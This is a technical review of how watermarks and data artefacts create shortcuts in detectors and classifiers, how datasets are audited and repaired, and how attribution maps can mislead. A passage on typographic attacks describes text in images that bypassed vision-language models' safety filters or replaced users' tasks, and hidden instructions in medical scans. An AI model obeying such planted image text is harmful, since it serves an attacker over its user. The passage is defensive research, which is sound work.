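Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector through its public interface. It flagged 4 of 100 genuine English recordings without a watermark and 13 of 100 with PerTh. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a large amount of synthetic speech with the PerTh watermark. Two other watermarks raised the count to 10 and 7, and a fourth lowered it to 0. With only 100 recordings per condition, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

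The commercial detector still caught nearly all the fakes after the mark was removed, presumably because it had also learned genuine signs of synthesis from its much larger training set. A shortcut can therefore cause false alarms even when the network has enough other evidence to do its main job well.

The remedy is to put the mark on both classes. Müller and Debus took the original training data and added a second copy in which every recording carried PerTh. Half of each class then carried the mark, so it no longer predicted whether a recording was genuine. The retrained detector had equal error rates of 14.4%, 14.6% and 17.4% on the three unmarked test sets, about the same as the control. Marking genuine recordings changed its false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point. The method needs no new recordings, but the developer has to know which mark to add and be able to add it. The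 experiment covered one mark and one type of detector.

### The missing test on images

A search found no study that ran the same experiment on still images, with invisible marks on only one class of the training data. The closest visual equivalent uses visible logos in video. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested ten detectors of AI-generated video. They had trained most of these on marked generated clips and unmarked real ones. They then erased the marks from generated clips and pasted a mark from the generator Sora 2 onto real clips.

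After the researchers erased the marks, the share of generated clips that the detectors recognised fell by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. After they pasted the mark onto real clips, the share recognised as real fell by up to 9 points, though one weak model improved slightly. For the most accurate detector, recognition fell from 78.4% to 69.3% on generated clips and from 86.4% to 77.8% on real ones. To control for damage from the editing software, the researchers also erased an unmarked patch of the same size, which lowered recognition by at most 2 points.

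These effects are much smaller than in the speech experiment, and their cause is less certain. One of the ten detectors, D3, needs no training, yet it lost 6.6 points when the marks disappeared. It can't have learned a shortcut from the marked clips, so at least some of the losses may have another cause. However, training on clips with erased and pasted marks recovered 3 to 4 points, which supports the shortcut explanation for part of the effect.

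Other image studies add marks only at test time, so the detectors have not been trained on them. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, added three kinds of invisible mark to real and manipulated faces. An EfficientNet-based detector recognised 52.7% of the unmarked fakes, but only 45.3%, 38.6% or 28.3% of the marked ones, depending on the mark. It still classified about 99% of real faces correctly. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust deepfake detector against deep image watermarking*, also found that three common networks performed worse on marked faces.

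In these tests, the marks made fakes look more genuine, whereas in the speech experiment they made genuine recordings look fake. Wu and colleagues suggest that the marks interfere with the traces that detectors rely on. The same mark could therefore make a detector either more or less likely to classify something as fake, depending on whether the detector's training data contained marked fakes.

A recent test of general-purpose models supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini to identify images that Gemini models had generated. Its accuracy was 10% lower on images with SynthID than on images without it, which is evidence against Gemini using SynthID as a sign of a fake. The researchers think the marking may smooth away some of the visible flaws that the model relies on.

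### Watermarks and words that mislead

Anyone who knows that a network responds to a mark can add that mark deliberately. Some watermarks that identify an image's origin are easy to copy. Ruhr University Bochum (2025) reports two attacks on watermarks that a generator embeds in an image while creating it. An attacker with a single watermarked image as a reference can make a real photograph appear to carry the same watermark.

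An attacker can also design a watermark to change a network's answer. Jia and colleagues (2020) presented Adv-watermark, which searches for ways to place an ordinary-looking visible watermark so that a classifier misclassifies the picture. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2020) used almost invisible marks in *Generating Image Adversarial Examples by Embedding Digital Watermarks*. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, their attack changed the answers of common networks in 95.5% of cases on average. The same networks had classified 91% to 96% of unmarked pictures correctly.

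The attack can try about 100 different watermarks on each picture and stops at the first one that works, so its 95% success rate is not the share of watermarks that mislead the network. If each watermark had only a 3% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others, at least one of 100 would succeed in 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%, of cases. A test with one random watermark per picture would then have suggested that the network was fairly robust.

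Models that combine images and text have a simpler weakness because they can read. A written word may affect their output more than the object it is attached to. Researchers call the deliberate use of such words a typographic attack and first described it for CLIP in 2021. The largest test with real photographs, a benchmark called SCAM, covered 99 vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, reports that misleading words lowered the accuracy of the models in SCAM by 26% on average. Words added by software had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so developers can test for the problem without photographing real notes. The newest models may do better or worse than this average.

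A word in the picture can also act as an instruction. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists studies in which text inside an image bypassed a model's safety filters or replaced the user's task. It proposes a defence for CLIP that finds and suppresses the components most responsible for the model's response to text, without retraining. This resembles the repair that restored CLIP's accuracy on trucks with logos, but it would be a poor fit for a network that has to read a dashboard.

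Medical images often have wide dark borders and legitimate labels, which leave room for such text, and a model may receive finer differences in brightness than a radiologist can see on screen. Text too faint or small for the radiologist to notice could therefore still reach the model, either as a false clue to the diagnosis or as an instruction about what to report. The SCAM result makes this risk plausible but does not measure it, because it concerns legible words in everyday photographs rather than hidden text in scans.

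### When an adversary replaces chance

Developers usually describe a network's reliability by its average error rate. This works for accidental artefacts as long as they stay about as common as they were in the test data. Suppose a mark appears on one image in 1,000 and changes the answer in 30% of those images. It causes about three extra errors per 10,000 images, which may be acceptable.

An attacker can put the mark on any image, so the figure of one in 1,000 no longer applies, and the chance of an error on the chosen image is 30%. If the attacker can first test the mark on a copy of the network and use only images on which it works, the chance approaches 100%. The network, the mark and the measured average are all unchanged.

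An attacker can also choose the moment, the patient or the warning light for which a wrong answer does most damage, whereas an accidental smudge on a camera lens is no more likely to appear when a child is behind the car than at any other time. The average error rate therefore sets no upper limit on the risk from an attack. Testing more random images doesn't help, because this only gives a more precise estimate of how often accidents happen.

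Some protections against accidents lose much of their value for the same reason. Averaging over 60 frames, as the telltale monitor can do, does not remove the effect of a sticker that stays in place. Two networks that each fail on one image in 1,000 would rarely fail together if their errors were independent, but an attacker can look for a mark that misleads both. This is easier if both networks started from the same pretrained network. An integrity watermark in the video from a car's camera can reveal later changes to the picture, but not a misleading sign in front of the lens.

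The possibility of an attack also affects whether a network should use a mark at all. Müller and Debus point out that a mark of origin can be useful when nobody has a reason to tamper with it. But because an attacker can add or remove it at will, Müller and Debus want the detector to ignore the mark and a separate program to check for it. If the program finds the mark, that counts as evidence about the file's origin but does not affect the detector's judgement of the recording.

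## Finding and removing artefacts in the training data

The speech detector was easy to repair because Müller and Debus knew which watermark was in the recordings. A developer who receives 20,000 photographs from several clinics usually doesn't know what marks they contain, or whether any are more common with one diagnosis. The developer can find out some of this by auditing the dataset before training the final network.

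### Utility and detectability

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, an audit method developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It uses attributes recorded for each image, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the image size. For each attribute, it measures utility (how much the attribute reveals about the label) and detectability (how well a network can read the attribute from the image). Attributes that score high on both are the most likely shortcuts. Some may be legitimate clues, so a subject expert has to review the ranking.

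Both measures build on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a share p of the images is malignant, the entropy of the label Y is:

H(Y) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit when half the images are malignant and 0 when all of them are. Utility is the mutual information (MI) between the attribute A and the label:

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the attribute.

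To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train networks to predict the attribute from the image. They divide the data into several parts, train on all but one, and predict the attribute for the remaining part. They repeat this until every image has a prediction, Â. Detectability is MI(A; Â), the mutual information between the true attribute A and the predictions.

A network can sometimes guess an attribute that left no trace in the picture. If most malignant cases share the attribute, it is enough to recognise the disease. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this with an artefact that did not exist. They left the images unchanged and gave each one a made-up attribute that correlated with the diagnosis. When the correlation was strong enough, networks predicted the attribute far better than chance. The researchers therefore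 measure what the prediction reveals among images with the same diagnosis, which is known as conditional mutual information:

CMI(A; Â|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A, Y)

For the made-up attribute, this value was indistinguishable from zero. G-AUDIT has the same aim but trains a separate network for each diagnosis.

Separating the data by label in this way is correct only when the label affects the data, as a disease affects how skin looks. It can mislead when the data affect the label. For instance, injuries and infections may be unrelated among all patients in intensive care, but both can be fatal. Among the patients who died, those without an injury are then more likely to have had an infection, so the two appear related. G-AUDIT therefore does not separate the data by label for such tasks.

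### A ruler and a morning appointment

In an invented set of 500 malignant and 500 benign skin photographs, a ruler appears in 60% of the malignant and 20% of the benign ones. Of the 400 photographs with a ruler, 75% are malignant, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Of the 600 without one, 33% are malignant, which leaves 0.918 bits. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.918, or 0.875 bits. The uncertainty was 1 bit before checking for a ruler, so the ruler's utility is 0.125 bits.

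The clinic also recorded which patients came in the morning, again 60% of the malignant cases and 20% of the benign ones. The time of day can be inferred from the picture only through the diagnosis. The table is for a hypothetical network that recognises both rulers and malignant lesions without error.

| | Ruler | Morning appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.125 bits | 0.125 bits |
| Images for which the network predicts the attribute correctly | 100% | 70% |
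| MI(A; Â), all images together | 0.971 bits | 0.125 bits |
| CMI(A; Â given Y), diagnoses separated | 0.846 bits | 0 bits |

The network reaches 70% accuracy by guessing "morning" for every malignant lesion and "afternoon" for every benign one. That beats the 60% from always guessing "afternoon", even though the network has seen no sign of the time. When malignant and benign lesions are tested separately, it makes the same guess for every image in each group, so its guesses contain no information about the time. Unlike the ruler, the appointment time can't serve as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

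### The audit of skin photographs

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, and grouped the diagnoses as malignant or benign. They adjusted the scores so that 0 means no relationship beyond chance and 1 means a complete relationship.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
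| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the file rather than the patient. The networks could still largely infer each picture's original height, even though all the pictures had been resized to the same dimensions. Drenkow and colleagues think the original size is a proxy for the type of camera or the clinic. Age, by contrast, is a risk factor for skin cancer, so using it may be justified. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility, so using it would not help a network in this collection.

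Even a utility of 0.05 means that, with two equally common classes, a mark matches the diagnosis in about 63% of images, compared with 50% for an unrelated mark. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial, fully detectable mark to the images and trained networks with different strengths of correlation between the mark and the diagnosis. They tested each network twice, once with the same correlation and once with the mark only on the opposite class. At the utility of the top three attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test. This is a deliberate worst case, since a real clinic is unlikely to produce such a complete reversal and none of the attributes in the table is perfectly detectable.

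Some evidence suggests that the ranking predicts actual harm. Pavlak and colleagues added various artificial artefacts to skin photographs and trained networks on the altered images. Artefacts with higher utility caused larger drops in AUC. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The audit covers only the data, so finding out whether a particular network depends on an artefact requires testing that network.

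### Attributes that nobody recorded

The table omits rulers, the best-known artefact in skin photographs, because ISIC 2019 has no entry for them. Pavlak and colleagues could include rulers in their audit of HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin photographs from two sites, because other researchers had published a list of the pictures with rulers and ink marks. Pavlak's team ranked the source of the picture as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink. They believe they were the first to report the problem with the source, which an audit of rulers alone would have missed.

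Text is the easiest unrecorded attribute to find, because text recognition software can search a whole collection. For *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran such software on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, and found text in 54.6% of them. The software performed poorly on images with more than 100 separate words, but these were only about 2% of the collection.

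In smaller datasets, people can check the results. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) used software to sort 980 images from science and mathematics questions by whether they contained English words, and a manual check of 40 images agreed with the software on 39. The software also found English words in 422 of 423 images after they were shrunk to at most 512 pixels. Developers often shrink images before training, but evidently they can't count on this to make the text unreadable.

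A list of all images with text may be too long to be useful, since most text does no harm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore screened medical exam questions in two steps in *MedQA-MM*. The language model GPT-5.4 first picked out the images with text, and a second check looked for text that gave away the answer or narrowed it down. This left 65 high-risk cases out of 7,706 questions. The researchers judged each mark by its role in the question, because an arrow, for example, is legitimate if the question asks what it points to. A measuring line on a diagnostic screen needs to be judged the same way. These questions were for testing finished models, but the two steps would also suit training images.

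Text recognition doesn't find rulers, ink or coloured borders, but clustering can help. Software groups images by similarity, and a person looks at a few examples from each group. Lin and colleagues sorted LAION-2B into 4,000 groups using CLIP's features. The groups with a lot of text contained book covers, posters, advertisements and presentation slides. The groupings depend on the features used. CLIP responds strongly to text, and grouping images by its features could easily miss a faint noise pattern.

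A third method is to score each image against a list of suspicious words. In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words* (2023), 45% of the images that best matched the word "marker" in a melanoma collection were malignant, compared with 32% of the rest. Someone would still have to check whether these images show marker ink. If they do, the developer can record whether each image contains ink and rerun the audit with this new attribute.

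### Cropping the logo from runway images

Cropping is the simplest repair when a mark always sits at the edge of an image. LARD is a public dataset for networks that find the runway during a landing approach. All 14,433 of its training images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery and adds a watermark. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, expect users to remove the watermark by cropping 300 pixels from the top and bottom of each image.

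The crop removes about 23% of the image but hardly any of the runway. The runway centres lie mostly in the middle of the picture, partly because the simulated aircraft only tilts up or down within a limited range. A network that also had to look for other aircraft might miss one in the removed strips. Earth Studio lets users choose where the attribution appears, so anyone who extends the dataset with a different setting has to change the crop too.

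Every image in LARD contains a runway, so the watermark can't help a detector tell whether a runway is present unless a developer adds runway-free photographs from another source. A detector could also come to rely on the watermark and perform worse on real camera images that lack it. Ducoffe and colleagues don't report testing for either problem, so cropping out the watermark is a precaution.

A precaution like this should be easy to write as a rule. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use LARD in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* to show how developers can turn the limits of a landing system into data quality requirements that they can verify on the images. One such requirement would be that no training image shows an attribution mark, and developers could check it with text recognition.

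### Covering the mark

A developer can cover a mark inside the picture with a black box. In the ruler example, a box over every ruler would appear in 60% of the malignant pictures and 20% of the benign ones, so its utility would still be 0.125 bits. A uniform black rectangle may also be easier to detect than a ruler.

Hospitals can create blank boxes in images when they remove patients' names. According to the *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023), they often used to discard the images entirely or blank out fixed areas, using a template for each type of image and model of scanner. If the template depends on the scanner model, the position of the box can reveal which model took the image.

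A search found no study that measured whether networks use the boxes that cover labels as shortcuts. The nearest evidence comes from Drenkow and colleagues' audit of 34,386 intensive-care records. The dataset used a negative number as a placeholder for missing patient temperatures, which made the gaps highly detectable. Covering the labels on the wrist radiographs did no visible harm, but that experiment did not test whether the network responded to the boxes.

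The remedy is to put boxes on some clean images too. In the ruler example, covering an area in 200 of the 400 benign pictures without a ruler would bring the share with a box to 60% in both classes. The extra boxes need to match the ones covering rulers in size and position, and they hide healthy skin or part of a lesion.

### Painting over it

Inpainting fills the area with invented pixels that match the surroundings. It looks better than a box, but in a medical image the invented pixels may hide a real finding or resemble one. Wang and colleagues used it to remove marks such as arrows from exam images. They located the mark, edited only a small section around it and put that section back into the otherwise unchanged image. They then checked whether the mark was gone, whether the medical content was intact and whether the edit had left new artefacts. Reviewers accepted 45 of the 46 edits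 they examined.

An edit that looks acceptable to a person can still affect a network. Lin and colleagues separated the effect of removing text from the damage done by the painting. They measured how well CLIP matched images to their captions before and after painting over either the text or random areas of the same shape taken from other images. The average score was 0.336 for the original images with text, 0.326 with the random areas painted over and 0.297 with the text painted over. About a quarter of the total drop therefore came from the painting itself.

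This control could also repair training data. If a developer paints over random areas in clean images until both classes contain the same share of painted images, traces of the painting no longer predict the label.

### Balancing the classes

A developer can also change which images are in the dataset instead of editing their pixels. Discarding every picture with a ruler would remove 60% of the malignant cases, probably including many of the most suspicious lesions. Discarding 250 of the 300 malignant pictures with a ruler is enough to reduce the ruler's utility to zero, because it then appears in 20% of each class, but this still removes half of the malignant cases.

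Taking new pictures avoids this loss. With 100 more malignant lesions photographed without a ruler and 300 more benign ones photographed with it, the ruler would appear in half of each class. But the new pictures can introduce another shortcut. If all 300 benign ones come from one clinic, that clinic's camera becomes a sign of a benign lesion. The Spanish COVID-19 dataset had a similar flaw because all its negative images came from one hospital.

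Balancing is easier with synthetic images, because a developer can produce the same scene with several tools. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) describe each aircraft position in a file that three satellite imagery providers, including Google Earth, and two flight simulators can turn into images. In the resulting set of about 110,000 images, the peculiarities of each source appear with much the same runways and viewing angles.

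The researchers trained detectors on different combinations of sources. A detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other sources. The researchers attribute this to how X-Plane models and textures its runways. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. This supports mixing sources, but the sources differ in more than their artefacts, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect was due to artefacts. The test images were also synthetic, and images from a real camera may differ from those of all five sources.

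### Adding the mark at random

Putting the artefact on both classes, as Müller and Debus did, works best for marks added by software, because the developer can start from clean data and stamp an identical mark on a random half of each class. The network loses only the image content the mark covers.

This is harder with rulers that were in the scene. If a developer pastes a digital ruler into a random half of all the pictures in the example, 80% of the malignant and 60% of the benign ones contain a ruler, and the utility falls from 0.125 to 0.035 bits rather than to zero. Pasting rulers only into benign pictures until both classes have 60% is probably worse. A pasted ruler differs slightly from a photographed one in its shadows and sharpness, and every pasted ruler would be in a benign picture, so a network that learned to tell the two apart could label those pictures benign from the ruler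 alone.

### Checking the repair

The developer can also use the audit to test a repair, by recording which images were edited and training a small network to tell them from the unedited ones. If the network succeeds and the edited images are more common in one class, the repair has left traces that a model could use as a shortcut to predict the class.

Pavlak and colleagues' experiments indicate how sensitive this check is. Their networks recognised images with added random noise perfectly when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, but the AUC fell to 0.71 at 0.01 and to 0.53, close to guessing, at 0.001. In another test with 36 combinations of artefact and correlation, the method detected the artefact in 32. The other four involved very light JPEG compression, where the AUC of networks trained to recognise malignant lesions changed by only 0.0003 on average. At least in these experiments,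 the artefacts that the method missed were too faint to do any harm.

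## Attribution maps: what they show and where they mislead

A dataset audit lists the artefacts that a network could use. To find out which ones a trained network does use, developers often compute attribution maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to the network's output. The maps usually show these scores as colours over the image. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for instance, red pixels count towards a class and blue pixels count against it.

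Someone who sees a logo brightly coloured in an attribution map will probably conclude that the network relies on the logo. Whether this is right depends partly on how the software calculates the attribution scores.

### Gradients

The simplest kind of map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes and all the others stay the same. The calculation is similar to the one used in training to update the network's adjustable numbers, but here those numbers stay fixed.

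Suppose a neuron has two inputs. One is a bright watermark pixel with a value of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5. The other is a dark pixel on a horse, with a value of 0.2 and a weight of 3.

output = 0.5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

The gradient is 0.5 for the watermark pixel and 3 for the horse pixel. The horse pixel's gradient would still be 3 if the pixel were black and contributed nothing. As Lapuschkin and colleagues point out, a gradient therefore describes how the output would react to a small change in the picture and doesn't strictly explain a decision.

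In a deep network, the gradient also varies from image to image. If the output is a probability already close to 100%, nearly all gradients are close to zero, including those of the pixels that made it so high.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output value and pass it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. The amount that a neuron receives is its relevance. The neuron passes this on to its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed:

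relevance passed to input i = relevance of the neuron × (xᵢ × wᵢ) / (sum of x × w over all inputs)

In the example, the watermark pixel receives 1.0 × 0.4/1.0 = 0.4 and the horse pixel 0.6. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. If the horse pixel had a weight of −1, the contributions would be 0.4 and −0.2, the output 0.2, and the relevances 0.4 and −0.2. The negative score means that the horse pixel lowered the output for the class.

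The basic rule fails when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and contributions of 5 and −4.9, their sum is only 0.1, and dividing by it gives the inputs 50 and −49. The LRP-ε variant makes this denominator larger. With ε = 1, the value *Resolving challenges* uses in the last layer, the inputs receive about 4.5 and −4.5. These scores are moderate, but only 0.09 of the original relevance reaches the inputs in total. Another variant, LRP-αβ, handles positive and negative contributions separately and usually gives the positive ones more weight.

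LRP scores depend on the choice of rule, because Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. They also show that the scores in a map can add up to the model's output and still mislead. In one of their examples, a rule gives every input's score the same sign as the output, so even a pixel that counted against the class appears to support it.

### Reviewing groups instead of single maps

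Each attribution map describes one decision, so a reviewer who checks a small sample can miss a rare artefact. If an artefact appears in 1% of the images, a reviewer who checks 50 random maps has only a 40% chance of seeing it, and would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to reduce this work. The software computes an LRP map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and measures how similar each pair is. Delzer and Bender give one common formula, in which d is the distance between two maps and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance:

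similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Suppose each map records only the shares of relevance in the corner and centre of the picture. Two maps with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) emphasise the corner, and a third with (0.1, 0.9) emphasises the centre. With σ = 0.3, the first two maps have a similarity of 0.89 to each other, and each has a similarity below 0.01 to the third.

The software then treats the maps as points and the similarities as links between them, and calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the links. Each group with almost no links to the rest produces one eigenvalue close to zero. If the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is much larger, there are probably four groups. A person looks at a few maps from each group and works out what they have in common.

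For the horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups of attribution maps. One group highlights the horse and rider, and another highlights hurdles and other features of riding competitions. The other two highlight the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The tag probably forms two groups because resizing all maps to the same shape puts it in a different place for each orientation.

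The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand, but only SpRAy showed them that the deep network also relied on the padding around aeroplanes.

SpRAy's groups are not always so clear. Delzer and Bender obtained two distinct groups from pictures of handwritten zeros, half red and half white, with a network that had learned to use the colour. In their main experiments, however, SpRAy struggled with complex features and with datasets where some combinations of class and artefact were very rare. Those rare images, such as a benign lesion with a ruler, are often the ones that would reveal a shortcut.

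### Which inner units respond

An attribution map shows where relevance lies but not what the network detects there. Relevance in the corner of a dashboard picture could come from a logo, its colour or the border behind it. Concept-level methods therefore examine the network's inner units. These are usually channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture.

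One such method, concept relevance propagation, works like LRP but passes relevance only through channels that the developer selects. The map shows where those channels contributed to the decision. The developer can also sort images by how much relevance a channel receives in each one. If the top-ranked images all carry a watermark, the channel probably responds to watermarks.

Delzer and Bender describe two ways for a developer who already suspects an artefact to calculate its artefact direction. The first is to train a simple classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the artefact, then take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The second is less affected by noise and amounts to subtracting the average activations without the artefact from the average with it. All the images should belong to one class, because otherwise the direction also includes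 differences between classes.

Suppose two activations average 3 and 1 with the artefact, and 1 and 1 without it. The artefact direction is (2, 0). If the class score rises by 0.3 per unit of the first activation and 0.5 per unit of the second, the sensitivity to the artefact is:

2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.6

A method called TCAV reports the share of images for which a small step towards the artefact raises the class score. Developers can also use the direction of that step when they correct a network.

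### Testing maps with a watermark

An attribution map can lead to a false alarm, where it highlights an artefact that the network doesn't rely on, or a miss, where the network relies on an artefact but the reviewer doesn't learn this from the map.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested for false alarms by training networks that learned different things about the same watermark, a light, translucent logo with text. They used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the confounded training data, the logo was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced data, it was on half of each. The third training set had no watermarks. The table gives the AUC of each kind of network on each kind of test data, with the logo always in the same place.

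| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Watermark-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Watermark-free | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The confounded networks' AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, so they were relying on it. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

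The researchers then computed maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using LRP-ε, LRP-αβ and three other methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of pictures between a black image and the real one, then multiplies that average by the pixel value. Gradient SHAP does much the same with random samples. Deconvolution passes the output signal back through the network and keeps only its positive parts.

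They also made two maps without using a network. One came from a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours. The other used the picture's pixel values as scores.

For each map, they divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average score of all pixels, ignoring plus and minus signs. A result of 1 means that the watermark received no more than the average. These are the results for dog pictures with the watermark:

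| Map | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Watermark-free networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Pixel values (no network) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same pictures scored between 0.97 and 1.24 with the five methods, so adding the watermark raised the score in every case. The increases for the balanced networks were false alarms, because the watermark carried no information about the class there. The edge filter gave the watermark about as much importance as most of the methods did for the balanced networks, although the filter has no access to a network.

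Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. In a comparison of only the confounded and balanced networks, the kind of training explained just 2% to 3%.

The 2% to 3% figure makes the maps look somewhat worse than they are, because it includes pictures without a watermark, where the two kinds of network hardly differ. For watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors suggest roughly 10% to 20%, except with deconvolution, where the figure varies more. Someone could detect the difference by comparing both kinds of network on hundreds of pictures, but not from a few maps of one network, because they would have no reference for how strongly the watermark should show up.

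The watermark-free networks produced the highest scores, but not all of these are clearly false alarms. The unfamiliar watermark lowered those networks' AUC from 0.898 on clean pictures to 0.871 and 0.847 on the two watermarked test sets, and their maps may partly reflect this effect.

Clark and colleagues repeated the test with overall brightness instead of a watermark, using 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In the confounded data, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.968 on similar data and 0.643 on balanced data, so they relied heavily on brightness. Yet with four of the five methods, the importance of brightness in the map depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, did better because it gave brightness slightly more importance in both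 darkened and brightened pictures only when the network had been trained on the confounded data.

### Why an unused watermark lights up

One reason is that methods which multiply a weight or gradient by the pixel value favour bright pixels. In the two-input neuron, the watermark pixel has only a sixth of the horse pixel's weight, but it receives 40% of the relevance because it is four times as bright.

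The effect depends on how the software stores colours. Suppose it stores black as 1 and white as 0, so that the watermark pixel becomes 0.2 and the horse pixel 0.8. An equivalent neuron gives the same output as before:

output = 3.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.0

The contributions are now −0.1 and −2.4, so the basic LRP rule gives the watermark pixel 4% of the relevance instead of 40%, even though the picture looks the same and the neuron's decision is the same.

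Clark and colleagues ran this experiment on real networks, which performed as well as before. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and another LRP variant, LRP-αβ, still highlighted the watermark, which the researchers attribute to its sharp edges.

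Contributions can also cancel in the output but not in the map. Suppose a watermark covers two pixels, both with a value of 0.8, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.5. They contribute 0.4 and −0.4, so the watermark has no effect on the output. A map that ignores signs still shows a strong score on both pixels. A signed map would show a red pixel next to a blue one, which might warn a careful reviewer. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs, so their results don't show whether signed maps would separate the networks better.

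A network can also use one watermarked pixel to cancel the watermark's effect on another. Suppose a translucent mark adds 0.4 to a fur pixel with a value of 0.3 and to a black background pixel next to it, giving values of 0.7 and 0.4. A neuron that subtracts the second from the first gives 0.3, the true value of the fur, with or without the mark. LRP assigns −0.4 to the background pixel, although that pixel contains no information about the animal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A developer who tried to correct the network by making it ignore this pixel would make it worse, because it could no longer subtract the watermark.

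Suppression probably wasn't the main cause in this study. If it had been, the balanced networks, which had learned to cope with the watermark, should have given it more importance than the watermark-free networks did, but they gave it less.

The study tested one fairly simple type of network, with each method at its default settings. Other networks or settings might do better, but Clark and colleagues argue that tuning a method to highlight the right features requires knowing those features in advance. They also did not control how much information the animals provided, so the maps may have given the animals at least as much importance as the watermark.

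Their results also give reason to doubt maps that look reassuring. A lit telltale is bright and has sharp edges, so a map may well highlight it even when the network bases its answer on another part of the frame. The reviewer would then see the highlight they hoped for and miss the shortcut. Clark and colleagues raise the same concern about brain lesions that stand out from the surrounding tissue in a scan.

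### Artefacts that nobody suspects

The watermark in these tests was easy to see, so a reviewer could ask whether it mattered. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the reviewer does not suspect an artefact. They planted three artefacts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each artefact accompanied one class.

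They first confirmed which networks relied on an artefact. They counted a network as faulty if, of the images the network had assigned to other classes, more than 85% switched to the class linked to the artefact once the artefact was added. For a normal network, this share had to stay below 10% for each of the three artefacts.

They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity, describing values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation keeps only the positive parts of the gradient signal.

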